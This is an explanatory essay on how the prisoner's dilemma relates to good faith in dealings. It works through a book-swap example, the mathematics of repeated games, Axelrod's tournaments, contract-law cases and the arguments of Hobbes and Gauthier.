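# When self-interested cooperation matches good faith, and how well the prisoner's dilemma describes the difference

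## The prisoner's dilemma, good faith and two meanings of "rational"

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by breaking an arrangement, whatever the other does, although both would rather keep it than have both break it. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists and philosophers have written about it since the 1950s, largely to work out when self-interested people will cooperate. Good faith, a far older idea, roughly means that people deal honestly even when they would gain by cheating. Roman judges applied it to sales and partnerships, and American and Canadian courts now read it into every contract. Much everyday cooperation is both self-interested and in good faith, so the two are easily confused.

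Suppose two collectors, Anna and Ben, live in different cities and have agreed by letter to swap books by posting them on the same day. Each prefers the other's book to their own but would most like to have both, since the two make a pair. They will never deal with each other again, they have no friends in common, and neither would go to court over a second-hand book. To Anna, her own book is worth 1, Ben's is worth 3, the pair is worth 5, and having neither is worth 0. Ben's values mirror hers.

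If Anna acts in good faith, she posts the book because she agreed to and Ben is relying on her. If she cares only about which books she ends up with, she keeps it.

### Why both players defect

| | Ben posts (cooperates) | Ben keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna posts (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna keeps (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna's payoff comes first in each cell. Game theorists call the two moves "cooperate" (C) and "defect" (D). They label the payoffs T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

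If Ben posts his book, Anna gets 3 by posting hers and 5 by keeping it. If he keeps his, she gets 0 by posting and 1 by keeping. Keeping is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better for her whatever Ben does, so she doesn't have to guess what he will do or even know what he wants. Ben can reason in the same way, so both keep their books and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by posting.

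The idea of an equilibrium leads to the same conclusion. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which in a game this short is a single move. If both players post, either one could switch and gain 2. If only one posts, that player could switch and gain 1. If both keep, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium, yet it is also the only one of the four outcomes that both players would trade for another.

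This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs (T above R, R above P and P above S), but their sizes matter for other purposes. Anna gains 3 or 4 when Ben posts his book, depending on whether she posts hers, and loses only 1 or 2 by posting hers. Each player therefore gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this feature led the philosopher David Gauthier to give the game a central place in moral philosophy. Ordinary trade has the feature too. The entry's example is a swap of coloured caps, and it seems to follow that any market has to overcome or avoid the dilemma.

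The numbers count only books. If the payoffs were meant to cover everything Anna cares about, and she would feel awful about cheating Ben, her 5 might fall below 3, and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American centre for research on military strategy, ran the first experiment on the game in January 1950. They wanted to know whether real people would reach the kind of equilibrium just described, called a Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash. They had two colleagues play a lopsided version of the game a hundred times for pennies. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, constant defection by both players would have earned one nothing and the other 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and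 a dollar. They actually made 40 cents and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium theory, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual theory.

Nash disagreed, and Flood and Dresher printed his comment alongside their results. He pointed out that a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one long game, because each player can react to what the other did earlier. Strictly, constant defection is still the only equilibrium when everyone knows which round is the last. But if each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, the pair are very nearly at equilibrium, and exactly at equilibrium if the stopping point is uncertain. Nash was struck by how much money the two players had failed to win,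 and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, added the prisoners a few months later, in May 1950, when he needed a story for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In his one-page handout, quoted in Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García's *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (2014), the police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one, and if neither does, both go free. T, R, P and S are therefore 1, 0, −1 and −2, which rank in the same order as in the book swap. Tucker called this a two-person dilemma. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions*.

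In Tucker's story, the suspects "cooperate" by staying silent and "defect" by confessing. If they are guilty, their victim may well hope that they defect. The two words are names for moves, so we need a separate argument to show that a given act of cooperation is good or a given defection bad.

### Two senses of "individually rational"

Nash was talking about the repeated game when he found two players short on rationality because they had cooperated too little. His remark doesn't contradict the argument from dominance, which makes defection the rational move in a single round. But the word "rational" easily shifts in meaning in this subject, and one phrase causes particular confusion.

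In the theory of repeated games, "individually rational" describes a payoff that is at least as high as the player can secure against the worst the others can do. The worst Ben can do to Anna is keep his book, and her best reply is to keep hers, which gets her 1. So any payoff of 1 or more is individually rational for her. Mutual defection gives her 1 and mutual cooperation gives her 3, so both qualify. Taking turns cheating each other would also qualify, since each would average 2.5. If Anna always posted her book and Ben always kept his, her payoff would not qualify, because she would get 0 when she could get 1 by keeping her book.

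In ordinary speech, calling cooperation "individually rational" means that a self-interested person would choose it. In the single swap, Anna would not. The outcome in which both get 3 is therefore individually rational in the technical sense, but posting, which is the only way to reach it, is not individually rational in the everyday sense. Game theorists have proved that patient players who meet again and again can sustain almost any individually rational payoffs. Mutual cooperation yields such payoffs, so it is one of the stable possibilities, but endless mutual cheating is another. Someone who confuses the two senses may wrongly conclude from the theorem that self-interested people who meet again and again will cooperate.

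The everyday sense of "rational" is also somewhat disputed. Two players who follow the dominance argument get 1 each, and two who ignore it get 3 each, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts "rational" and "irrational" in quotation marks when it describes this result. Most writers on the game accept the result and say that what is rational for individuals can be bad for the group. Others think the result counts against the idea that a rational person must always choose the act with the highest payoff.

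### What good faith asks beyond cooperating

Good faith means keeping to the terms and evident purpose of an arrangement, without deceit or exploiting its gaps, even when a breach would be to your advantage. It requires more of Anna than posting the book. If she posts a copy with ten pages missing and hasn't told Ben, she has made the move marked "cooperate", but he still has reason to complain.

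The Roman statesman Cicero describes a lawsuit of this kind in *On Duties*, written in 44 BC. A man named Claudius owned a tall house on the Caelian Hill in Rome. The augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, ordered him to pull down the parts that blocked their view. He sold the house instead to Calpurnius, who learned about the order only when the augurs served it on him. Calpurnius demolished those parts, found out that Claudius had known about the order before the sale, and sued for whatever the seller owed him "in good faith". The judge made Claudius bear the loss. Cicero wanted more candour than the courts enforced. He thought that a grain merchant who reached Rhodes during a food shortage, ahead of other ships, ought to tell the buyers that more grain was on its way.

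Modern judges tend to ask for less. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), a group of condominium corporations had hired Mr. Callow's company to clear snow for two winters, under a contract they could end for any reason on ten days' notice. They decided to end it before the second winter but didn't tell him. Through the summer they let him believe that he would probably get a renewal, and he did extra work for free to encourage one. They gave him notice in September, too late for him to find another winter contract. The majority held that the corporations had no duty to warn him or to sacrifice their interests for his, but that they had broken the contract by misleading him. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, noting that the corporations had a right to cancel for any reason and arguing that they had not lied or knowingly misled anyone.

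So Cicero's standard and the Canadian one differ on how much candour good faith requires. Under Cicero's, silence about a known fact can be a breach, while under the Canadian standard a breach requires actively misleading the other party. Both standards go beyond the written terms, though. The corporations lost even though they gave the notice they had promised.

Respect for an arrangement's purpose is harder to define. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, refers to "faithfulness to an agreed common purpose". The legal scholar Jay Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, discusses a New Jersey case in which a tenant held an option that required both notice and a payment. The tenant gave notice but never paid, largely because the landlord and the landlord's lawyer kept avoiding the subject until it was too late to pay. The landlord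 had broken no express term, but the state's supreme court still found a breach of good faith. Other courts don't go that far. When Burger King let a competing outlet open near a franchisee named Weaver's two restaurants in Great Falls, Montana, a federal appeals court ruled that he had no good-faith claim unless the company had broken an express term. Feinman objects, with some justification, that on this reading the duty of good faith adds nothing to the contract.

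These cases reflect a dispute about what good faith means. Robert Summers, whose analysis the Restatement adopted, understood good faith by what it rules out, including conduct that offends community standards of decency and fairness. Steven Burton thought this too vague and argued that a party acts in bad faith when it tries to take back opportunities it gave up by signing. Judge Richard Posner held a similar view. He saw the doctrine as a guess at the terms the parties would have negotiated had they foreseen the problem, with no altruism involved. If Burton and Posner are right, two self-interested people have good reason to want a rule of good faith when they sign, since it saves them from having to guard against every trick. But this doesn't show that either of them will gain by obeying the rule later, when a trick becomes available, which is the situation the prisoner's dilemma describes.

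Self-interest can also conflict with good faith when nobody can see what a person does. Anna could keep her book and write to Ben that the post office must have lost it, and he would have no way to check. Cicero quotes a country proverb about the honest man, with whom "you can safely play at odd and even in the dark". The players in that game flash some fingers and guess the number, so in the dark each has to take the other's word for it. Cicero argues that nothing wrong can ever be to a person's advantage, which would mean that Anna gains nothing by lying. But this removes the conflict only by changing what counts as an advantage, since Anna would end up with both books.

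There is also a limit to what good faith requires. Cicero admired Quintus Scaevola, who thought a farm he was buying was worth more than the seller was asking and paid 100,000 sesterces over the price. People at the time called that honest but hardly shrewd. He was being generous, and he would have deceived nobody by paying the asking price.

A game theorist can fairly reply that the table still works if "cooperate" means posting a sound copy, honestly described, so that the missing pages count as a defection. But whoever draws the table has to decide what counts as cooperating, and they need to know what good faith requires before they can do that.

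They may get the answer from the people around them. A social norm is a shared rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe enough others follow it and expect them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* treats this condition as crucial. Collectors who swap by post might have a norm of listing every torn page. If Anna would list them even in a town where nobody else does, her good faith is a principle of her own.

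### Same conduct and same motive

Whether self-interest and good faith match depends on whether we compare the conduct they call for or the motives they supply. In the single swap they call for different conduct, but they might call for the same conduct if Anna and Ben expected to trade every month for years. The motives can differ even when the conduct is identical.

Immanuel Kant's example of the shopkeeper is usually used to illustrate the difference. As the philosopher David Velleman presents it, one shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. Another would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant thought that only the second man's act had moral worth. That view is contested, but the difference matters in practice either way. A customer can't tell the two men apart by counting her change. The difference would show if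 she were a tourist on her last day in town and too hurried to count, because the first man would then have no reason to be honest. She would be hoping for trustworthiness, a settled readiness to do what one is relied on to do. A long record of correct change is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it looks if honesty was always in the shopkeeper's interest.

There are four main positions on how the prisoner's dilemma relates to good faith. Many game theorists hold that good faith usually serves self-interest, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward honesty and punish cheating. Gauthier and others argue that a rational person keeps faith even when a breach would be to their advantage, since people disposed to do so have access to bargains that opportunists do not. A third view is that good faith is a norm, not a strategy, so people who keep it are following a shared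 rule rather than working out their best move. A fourth is that many supposed prisoner's dilemmas are other games, such as the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best move for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate.

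## The case that repeated dealing makes good faith pay

Suppose Anna and Ben agree to swap books every month. The values stay the same, and neither knows which swap will be the last. If Anna keeps her book in March, Ben can keep his in April, so she must weigh what she gains by cheating against the swaps she stands to lose. Many game theorists think this explains most honest dealing. In their view, two people who expect to keep meeting don't need a conscience or a court to hold them to a bargain.

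The idea is older than game theory. In the eighteenth century David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but whoever got help first would have no reason to return it, so they work alone and lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf think that Hume and Thomas Hobbes both saw how people could avoid this outcome, by no longer cooperating with anyone who has cheated them. In the 1970s the political theorist Michael Taylor used this point against Hobbes's argument that people need a state to make them keep their agreements. That argument is weaker if people would keep many agreements anyway for the sake of future dealings.

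### How likely the next meeting has to be

Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that Anna and Ben will make another swap after the current one. On average they will make 1/(1 − δ) swaps, or four if δ = 0.75. The same sums apply if they are sure to go on but care less about next month's books than this month's, with δ as the weight they give to next month.

Now suppose that both of them use the grim trigger, the strategy that Nash described in his comment on the first experiment. Each posts until the other keeps a book, and from then on keeps every book. If Anna always posts, she can expect a total of

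R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If she keeps her book this month, she gets T now and P in every later month, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large as the second when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is easier to interpret if we compare the temptation to cheat with the value of honest trade. Let g be the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) divided by the monthly benefit of mutual cooperation (R − P). The condition then becomes

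δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the book swap, T − R and R − P are both 2, so g = 1 and the threshold is 1/2. With δ = 0.75, Anna expects 12 from posting every month and 8 from cheating now. With δ = 0.4, she expects 5 from posting and about 5.7 from cheating, so she cheats.

Ben's threat also has to be one he would carry out. He would, because once Anna has cheated, he expects her to keep her book every month, and his best reply is to keep his too. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame-perfect" when the strategies remain best replies after any sequence of moves, even one the players never expect to see. Two players using the grim trigger meet this test whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

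The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, points out that no strategy can sustain cooperation under conditions where the grim trigger fails. So if δ is below 1/2, no threat from Ben would make it worth Anna's while to post every month. Above 1/2, a milder threat is often enough. If he and Anna keep their books for N months and then return to honest swaps, the punishment still deters her as long as δ + δ² + … + δᴺ is at least g. With δ = 0.75, one month of punishment is too short (0.75 is less than 1), but two months are enough (0.75 + 0.56 = 1.31).

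This is a strong argument, and it assumes very little. Anna and Ben don't have to like each other or know each other's motives. If Ben treats a book with ten missing pages as a defection, Anna has a selfish reason to send complete ones, so the argument applies to the condition of the books as well as to whether she posts them. It also gets stronger as dealings get longer. With δ = 0.9, honesty is in Anna's interest unless cheating gains her more than nine times the monthly benefit of honest trade. According to the encyclopedia, people have used the same reasoning to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers leave better tips in local restaurants.

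But the condition has to hold every month, not just on average. With δ = 0.75, Anna stands to lose 6 in future trade by cheating. If one month she could gain 10 by keeping a book she owes Ben, it is in her interest to keep it, however many honest swaps came before.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew in the 1950s, long before anyone had published a proof, that patient players could sustain cooperation and many other outcomes. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) proved it for outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single game, using the threat of returning permanently to that equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a broader version.

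For two players, their theorem applies to any pair of average payoffs that is feasible, meaning that some mixture of the game's outcomes would produce it, and that gives each player strictly more than they can secure against the worst the other can do (in the book swap, more than 1). Whenever δ is close enough to 1, the endlessly repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. The players must be able to see each other's past moves and coordinate on a public random event such as a coin toss, though without one they can still come as close to the payoffs as they like. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, because it can fail when the players' payoffs always rise and fall together.

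The proof gives explicit strategies. After any breach, each player does whatever hurts the other most for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original arrangement. If either shirks during the punishment, it starts again, which gives both a reason to punish even when doing so hurts them.

For Anna and Ben, the theorem covers honest swaps every month. It also covers honest swaps in one month out of ten, which bring an average of 1.2 each, and arrangements in which Ben takes nearly all the gains. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for any δ, so the theorem shows only that patient, self-interested people could cooperate. It doesn't by itself show how patient a particular pair would need to be.

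Taking turns cheating can even be easier to sustain than honesty. Suppose Anna and Ben alternate, so that each month one posts a book while the other keeps both. The one who posts gets 0 this month, 5 the next, and so on, while refusing would bring 1 every month. Posting is worthwhile when 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/4. If the continuation probability δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, they could sustain this arrangement but not the honest monthly swap, which is better for both over the long run.

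The economist Ken Binmore, who regards morality as a product of repeated games, thinks that people use shared ideas of fairness to settle on one of the many equilibria. If he is right, self-interest can keep Anna and Ben at an honest equilibrium but does not explain how they reached it.

### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod looked for strategies that do well when players don't know what strategy the other player is using. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the book swap. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, got the highest score. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which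 had 62 entries from designers who had all seen the results of the first.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, which in his usage means it is never the first to defect. It is retaliatory, so others can't exploit it for long, and forgiving, since it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. It is also clear, so others can work out what to expect from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eight nice programs in the first tournament took the top eight places.

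Friedman entered the grim trigger, in theory the best deterrent, in both tournaments. It finished 7th of 14 in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where Axelrod reports that it did worst of the 39 nice entries. It did poorly against programs that defected occasionally to test what would go unpunished, because after one defection it defected for the rest of the game. It had no way to announce this threat, so the other programs could detect it only by defecting, when it was too late to restore cooperation.

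Tit for tat is a weaker deterrent. If Ben plays it, Anna can cheat one month and make amends the next, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. She gains nothing by this if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3 rather than 1/2. But when δ is above 2/3, Ben does better not to retaliate if Anna cheats anyway. If he retaliates and both carry on with tit for tat, they will take turns cheating each other. With δ = 0.75, he can expect about 11.4 from then on, compared with 12 if he overlooks the offence and honest swaps resume. So tit for tat is a best reply to itself, but it isn't generally subgame-perfect.

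Later work has corrected some of the lessons drawn from the tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study that divided the entries in Axelrod's first tournament into random groups and had the group winners play each other. The programs that had originally come second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat. Another researcher found that the ranking of simple strategies depends on the exact payoffs. In an anniversary tournament that followed Axelrod's rules closely, tit for tat finished 14th of 50. The designer of one of the two best programs had guessed which strategies people would enter. His program played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to a strategy tailored to that opponent.

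Another anniversary tournament showed that a program could win without relying much on reciprocity. A team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 accepted entries. Their programs recognised one another by an opening sequence of moves. A chosen "master" program won because most of the team's other programs let it exploit them and defected against every other opponent.

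Clarity has held up worst of Axelrod's four properties. Researchers have since trained neural networks on a library of strategies, and one network, whose moves are hard to predict, would have beaten tit for tat in either of the original tournaments. The case for being nice and retaliatory is stronger. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak proved that, as δ approaches 1, a population using any strategy with both properties can resist groups of invaders almost as large as itself, the most any strategy can achieve. But many strategies have both properties, so the result isn't specific to tit for tat.

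### Mistakes and forgiveness

So far Anna and Ben have never made a mistake. Suppose Ben posts his book in April but the parcel gets lost. If both use the grim trigger, the swaps end for good. If both use tit for tat, Anna keeps her book in May while Ben posts his, Ben keeps his in June while Anna posts hers, and they go on taking turns until another mistake breaks the pattern. In the long run, the pair spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, so the average payoff is (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation. This holds however rare the mistakes are, as long as they happen at all and the game goes on long enough.

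Ben can stop the feud by overlooking some defections at random, a strategy called generous tit for tat. If he overlooks too many, Anna can exploit him. Suppose he lets a defection pass with probability f and both players are very patient. If Anna cheats once and then returns to honesty, she gains 2 now and loses 3 next month with probability 1 − f. She gains nothing overall as long as f is at most 1/3. If she cheats every month, she averages 5f + (1 − f), which is no more than the 3 she would get from honesty as long as f is at most 1/2. The stricter limit applies, so Ben can safely forgive up to one defection in three. (The encyclopedia's figure is a quarter, but its formula yields a third.) Less patient players have to be less forgiving. With δ = 0.75, the first limit falls to one in nine.

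A player who knows they have made a mistake can also repair the damage. The economist Robert Sugden studied strategies in which a player who has defected by accident atones by cooperating more than usual in later rounds. A tournament in which one move in ten changed at random gives some further support for leniency. Tit for tat came sixth of 21 and lost to a more patient version that retaliates only after two defections in a row. But when mistakes are so common that a player's moves are little better than random, unconditional defection is the best reply.

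Simulations of evolution have helped show which strategies survive when players make mistakes. Strategies that earn more become more common, while random changes introduce new ones. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that most of their simulated populations ended in constant defection. When a strategy very close to tit for tat was present at the start, it drove out the defectors but then gave way to generous tit for tat. The following year they let players respond to their own last move as well as their opponent's, and 90 per cent of the runs reached steady cooperation. In most of these runs, the winning strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that brought T or R and changes one that brought P or S, so a pair can recover quickly from a single mistake.

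Nowak's (2026) simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* bear on the gap that the folk theorem leaves. He found that populations of 100 with few mutations often got stuck at low payoffs. Populations of 1,000, in which about one player in a hundred tried a random new strategy each generation, reached the highest available payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tested. Where mutual cooperation gave the highest payoff, players who could remember two rounds settled on nice strategies that could recover from mistakes. Large populations did better partly because their greater variety of strategies slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation, which lets defectors back in.

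So there is some reason to think cooperation will emerge, not just that it can. Still, Nowak's result depends on new strategies often being extreme, with players almost certain to cooperate or almost certain to defect after a given outcome. Most of his simulations also assume an endless game and players who don't discount the future. And where taking turns to defect had a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, the populations evolved to take turns. Evolution in these models favours whatever brings higher payoffs, which in the book swap happens to be honesty.

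### When both players know the last round

The argument changes if Anna and Ben agree to make exactly twelve swaps. In the twelfth month nobody can punish a cheat, so both keep their books. In the eleventh, each knows that the other will keep next month's book whatever happens, so neither gains by posting, and both keep their books again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier month, so constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

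The unravelling argument seems to threaten any human relationship, since everyone dies. Gregory Kavka observed that it requires only that the players share knowledge of some upper limit on the number of rounds, and a shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they won't make more than a trillion transactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies persuasively that the usual model has no upper limit, because the probability of another round never falls to zero. Cooperation would start to unravel only if the shopkeeper and the customer could both work out the date on which the future stops mattering enough to sustain it, and each knew that the other had done so.

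The more ambitious reply works even when both players know which round is last. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assumed that one player is slightly unsure what the other is like. For example, Ben might think there is a small probability p that Anna can only play tit for tat. If Anna defects when tit for tat would have her cooperate, she reveals that she is an ordinary self-interested player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect from then on. Early in a long game, she would lose too much by revealing this, so even a self-interested Anna imitates tit for tat, and Ben does best to cooperate with her for most of the game.

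Their proof implies that, with the payoffs of the book swap, Anna will certainly imitate tit for tat as long as more than 2 + 6/p rounds remain. If p is one in ten, that means until the last 62 rounds. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has a ceiling, which depends on p but not on the length of the game. For the same p, the ceiling is about 330 rounds, a third of a game of a thousand rounds but about 3 per cent of a game of ten thousand. These bounds guarantee no cooperation in a series of twelve swaps, but they are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, and cooperation may last a good deal longer than they guarantee.

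Anna and Ben can cooperate even if Ben knows that Anna isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a related proof that a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly on people and found that it predicted their play well.

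Fudenberg and Maskin showed, however, that even a very slight suspicion of facing an unusual player can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, depending on which kind of player people suspect. The 1982 result favours cooperation because its unusual player reciprocates. It therefore makes self-interested honesty depend on people believing that some others may return good treatment without calculating.

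In the model, self-interest and good faith also differ at the end of the game. A self-interested Anna stops posting books once too few rounds remain, whereas someone acting in good faith posts the last one too. The position is worse when only one side knows that the end is near, as in the summer before the condominium corporations dropped Mr. Callow. In their dealings with him, they had little to lose by misleading him.

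### Breaches that the other side may not notice

The grim trigger works only if Ben notices when Anna cheats. Suppose that she keeps her own copy and posts a good facsimile, which Ben will recognise as a fake with probability q. If he does, cooperation ends. If he doesn't, the swaps go on as before. Anna gains T − R now, and with probability q she loses R − P in every later month. The expected loss is qδ/(1 − δ) times R − P. Dividing both sides by R − P shows that keeping faith pays only if

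g ≤ δq/(1 − δ).

With g = 1 and δ = 0.75, the right-hand side is 3q, so Ben has to catch at least one fake in three. The table gives the figures for shorter and longer relationships.

| Continuation probability (δ) | Average number of swaps | Largest g at which honesty pays if Ben notices every breach | Lowest q at which honesty pays if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
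| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1/19 |

Long relationships can make up for quite poor detection. At δ = 0.95, Ben would only have to spot about one fake in nineteen. But the two ways of cheating that matter most to good faith, deceit and the exploitation of gaps, tend to be hard to detect. Because q varies between breaches, Anna can also choose to cheat where she is less likely to be caught. She might never dare to keep a book outright, yet say nothing about a repaired binding that Ben would almost certainly miss. For any given δ, there is a value of q below which she has no selfish reason to be honest, and when q is zero, no amount of future trade will give her one.

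Closer inspection would raise q, but if Ben sometimes mistakes a genuine copy for a fake, a harsh response will punish Anna when she has done nothing wrong. He then has to be severe enough to deter fraud but lenient enough that the two can recover from his mistakes.

### Partners who cannot punish or leave

Anna's incentive also depends on what Ben can do once he has caught her. Suppose he lives somewhere remote and badly needs contact with another collector. He keeps posting even when Anna cheats him, because he would rather lose a book each month than lose touch with her. She then gets 5 every month instead of 3. Raising δ doesn't help, since a longer relationship only gives her more months to cheat. Ben isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because he prefers cooperating alone to mutual defection. A worker whose employer underpays them by an hour each week may be in the same position if no other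 job is within reach.

In most dealings people can walk away. Philip Kitcher and John Batali simulated a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players could refuse to play. Players using one strategy cooperated with anyone who had never defected on them and refused to play with anyone who had. Cooperation in the simulated populations sometimes fell, but it was high most of the time.

The threat of leaving deters a cheat only if the cheat would be worse off without the person who leaves. If Anna could get a payoff of 2 each month without Ben, she would lose only 1 a month by driving him away, and the continuation probability needed to keep her honest would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If she could replace him at once with an equally good partner, she would lose nothing, and no continuation probability would be high enough. She would then have a selfish reason to treat Ben honestly only if her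 next partner might hear how she had treated him.

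## The case that a rational agent keeps faith even when a breach would pay

Suppose Ben's book has already arrived. Anna will never deal with him again, and no other collector will hear what she does next, so the threats that keep people honest in repeated dealings don't apply. Gauthier thought she should still post her own book, and that she could reach this conclusion without caring about Ben.

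### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes discussed a case like this in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government would live in a state of war and that reason would lead them to end it by agreement, so one of his laws of nature is that people should perform the agreements they make. He then imagines a "Foole" who asks whether breaking an agreement might sometimes be reasonable, if reason tells each person to pursue their own good. Zenzinger explains in *The Resurgence of the Foole* that Hobbes's whole project depends on having an answer, because nobody will make an agreement that they expect the other side to break. The hard case for Hobbes is Anna's, where the other party has already performed.

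Hobbes answers that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies, and no group will knowingly take in someone who breaks agreements. A cheat can get in only if the group misjudges them, and it would be foolish to stake one's life on that. If a breach does turn out well, Hobbes would put it down to luck. If he is right, the loss of future allies would outweigh whatever Anna gained by keeping her book.

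This is an early version of the argument from repeated dealing, and it has the same gap. David Hume described the person who would exploit it in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admitted that the knave would be hard to convince. He could only point to what honest people value, such as peace of mind, and add that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often get carried away and ruin themselves.

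A defender of Hobbes could add that safe breaches are rare and that people overrate their skill at spotting them, so a rule of always being honest may serve them better than deciding case by case. That is probably right for most people. But on this argument, a knave who judged the risks well would have no reason to be honest.

Gauthier thought Hobbes had conceded too much. On his reading, Hobbes's reasonable person differs from the Foole only in looking further ahead, and someone who keeps agreements for later benefits "exhibits no real constraint". In Gauthier's view, Hobbes needed to say that keeping an agreement can be rational even when you lose by it, as long as you benefit from being the sort of person who keeps agreements. Gauthier also objected to Hobbes's other remedy, a sovereign who punishes cheats, because people who could keep faith without a sovereign would save the expense.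 Zenzinger replies on Hobbes's behalf that this objection works only if people can keep faith without a sovereign, which is the point in dispute.

### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier starts from the Foole's own idea of rationality. A "straightforward maximizer" like the Foole always picks the act with the highest expected payoff, given what others are likely to do. A "constrained maximizer" has the same desires but reasons differently. She looks for a joint strategy, a plan that gives each person a part, that would divide the gains fairly and leave everyone better off than if they all maximized separately. If, given how likely the others are to do their parts, she expects to do better by taking part than she would if everyone maximized separately, she does her part without asking whether cheating would bring her even more. Otherwise she acts as the Foole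 would, so she isn't an easy target.

Gauthier judges fairness by how much of their possible gain each person gives up. The best deal Anna could hope for is one that leaves Ben no worse off than having no deal. If he always posted and she posted one time in three, he would average 1 and she would average about 4.3, which is 3.3 more than she gets when both keep their books. An honest swap gains each of them only 2, so each gives up 40 per cent of their possible gain. Any other efficient deal would make one of them give up a larger share. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers settle on the deal that makes the largest of these sacrifices as small as possible. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, doubts that they would always do so, but in a symmetrical case like this one most rules of fair division lead to the same deal.

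If everyone's disposition is visible, a self-interested person has reason to be a constrained maximizer. Nobody posts a book to a straightforward maximizer, so she gets 1 from every swap. A constrained maximizer gets 3 when she meets another of her kind and 1 when she doesn't. If a fraction r of collectors are constrained maximizers, she averages 1 + 2r, which is more than the straightforward maximizer gets if there are any others like her and the same if there are none.

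The dominance argument doesn't apply here. Anna would get more by keeping her book, whatever Ben's disposition, only if his conduct didn't depend on hers. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they take to be like themselves, so someone they can see is a cheat never gets the chance to take 5.

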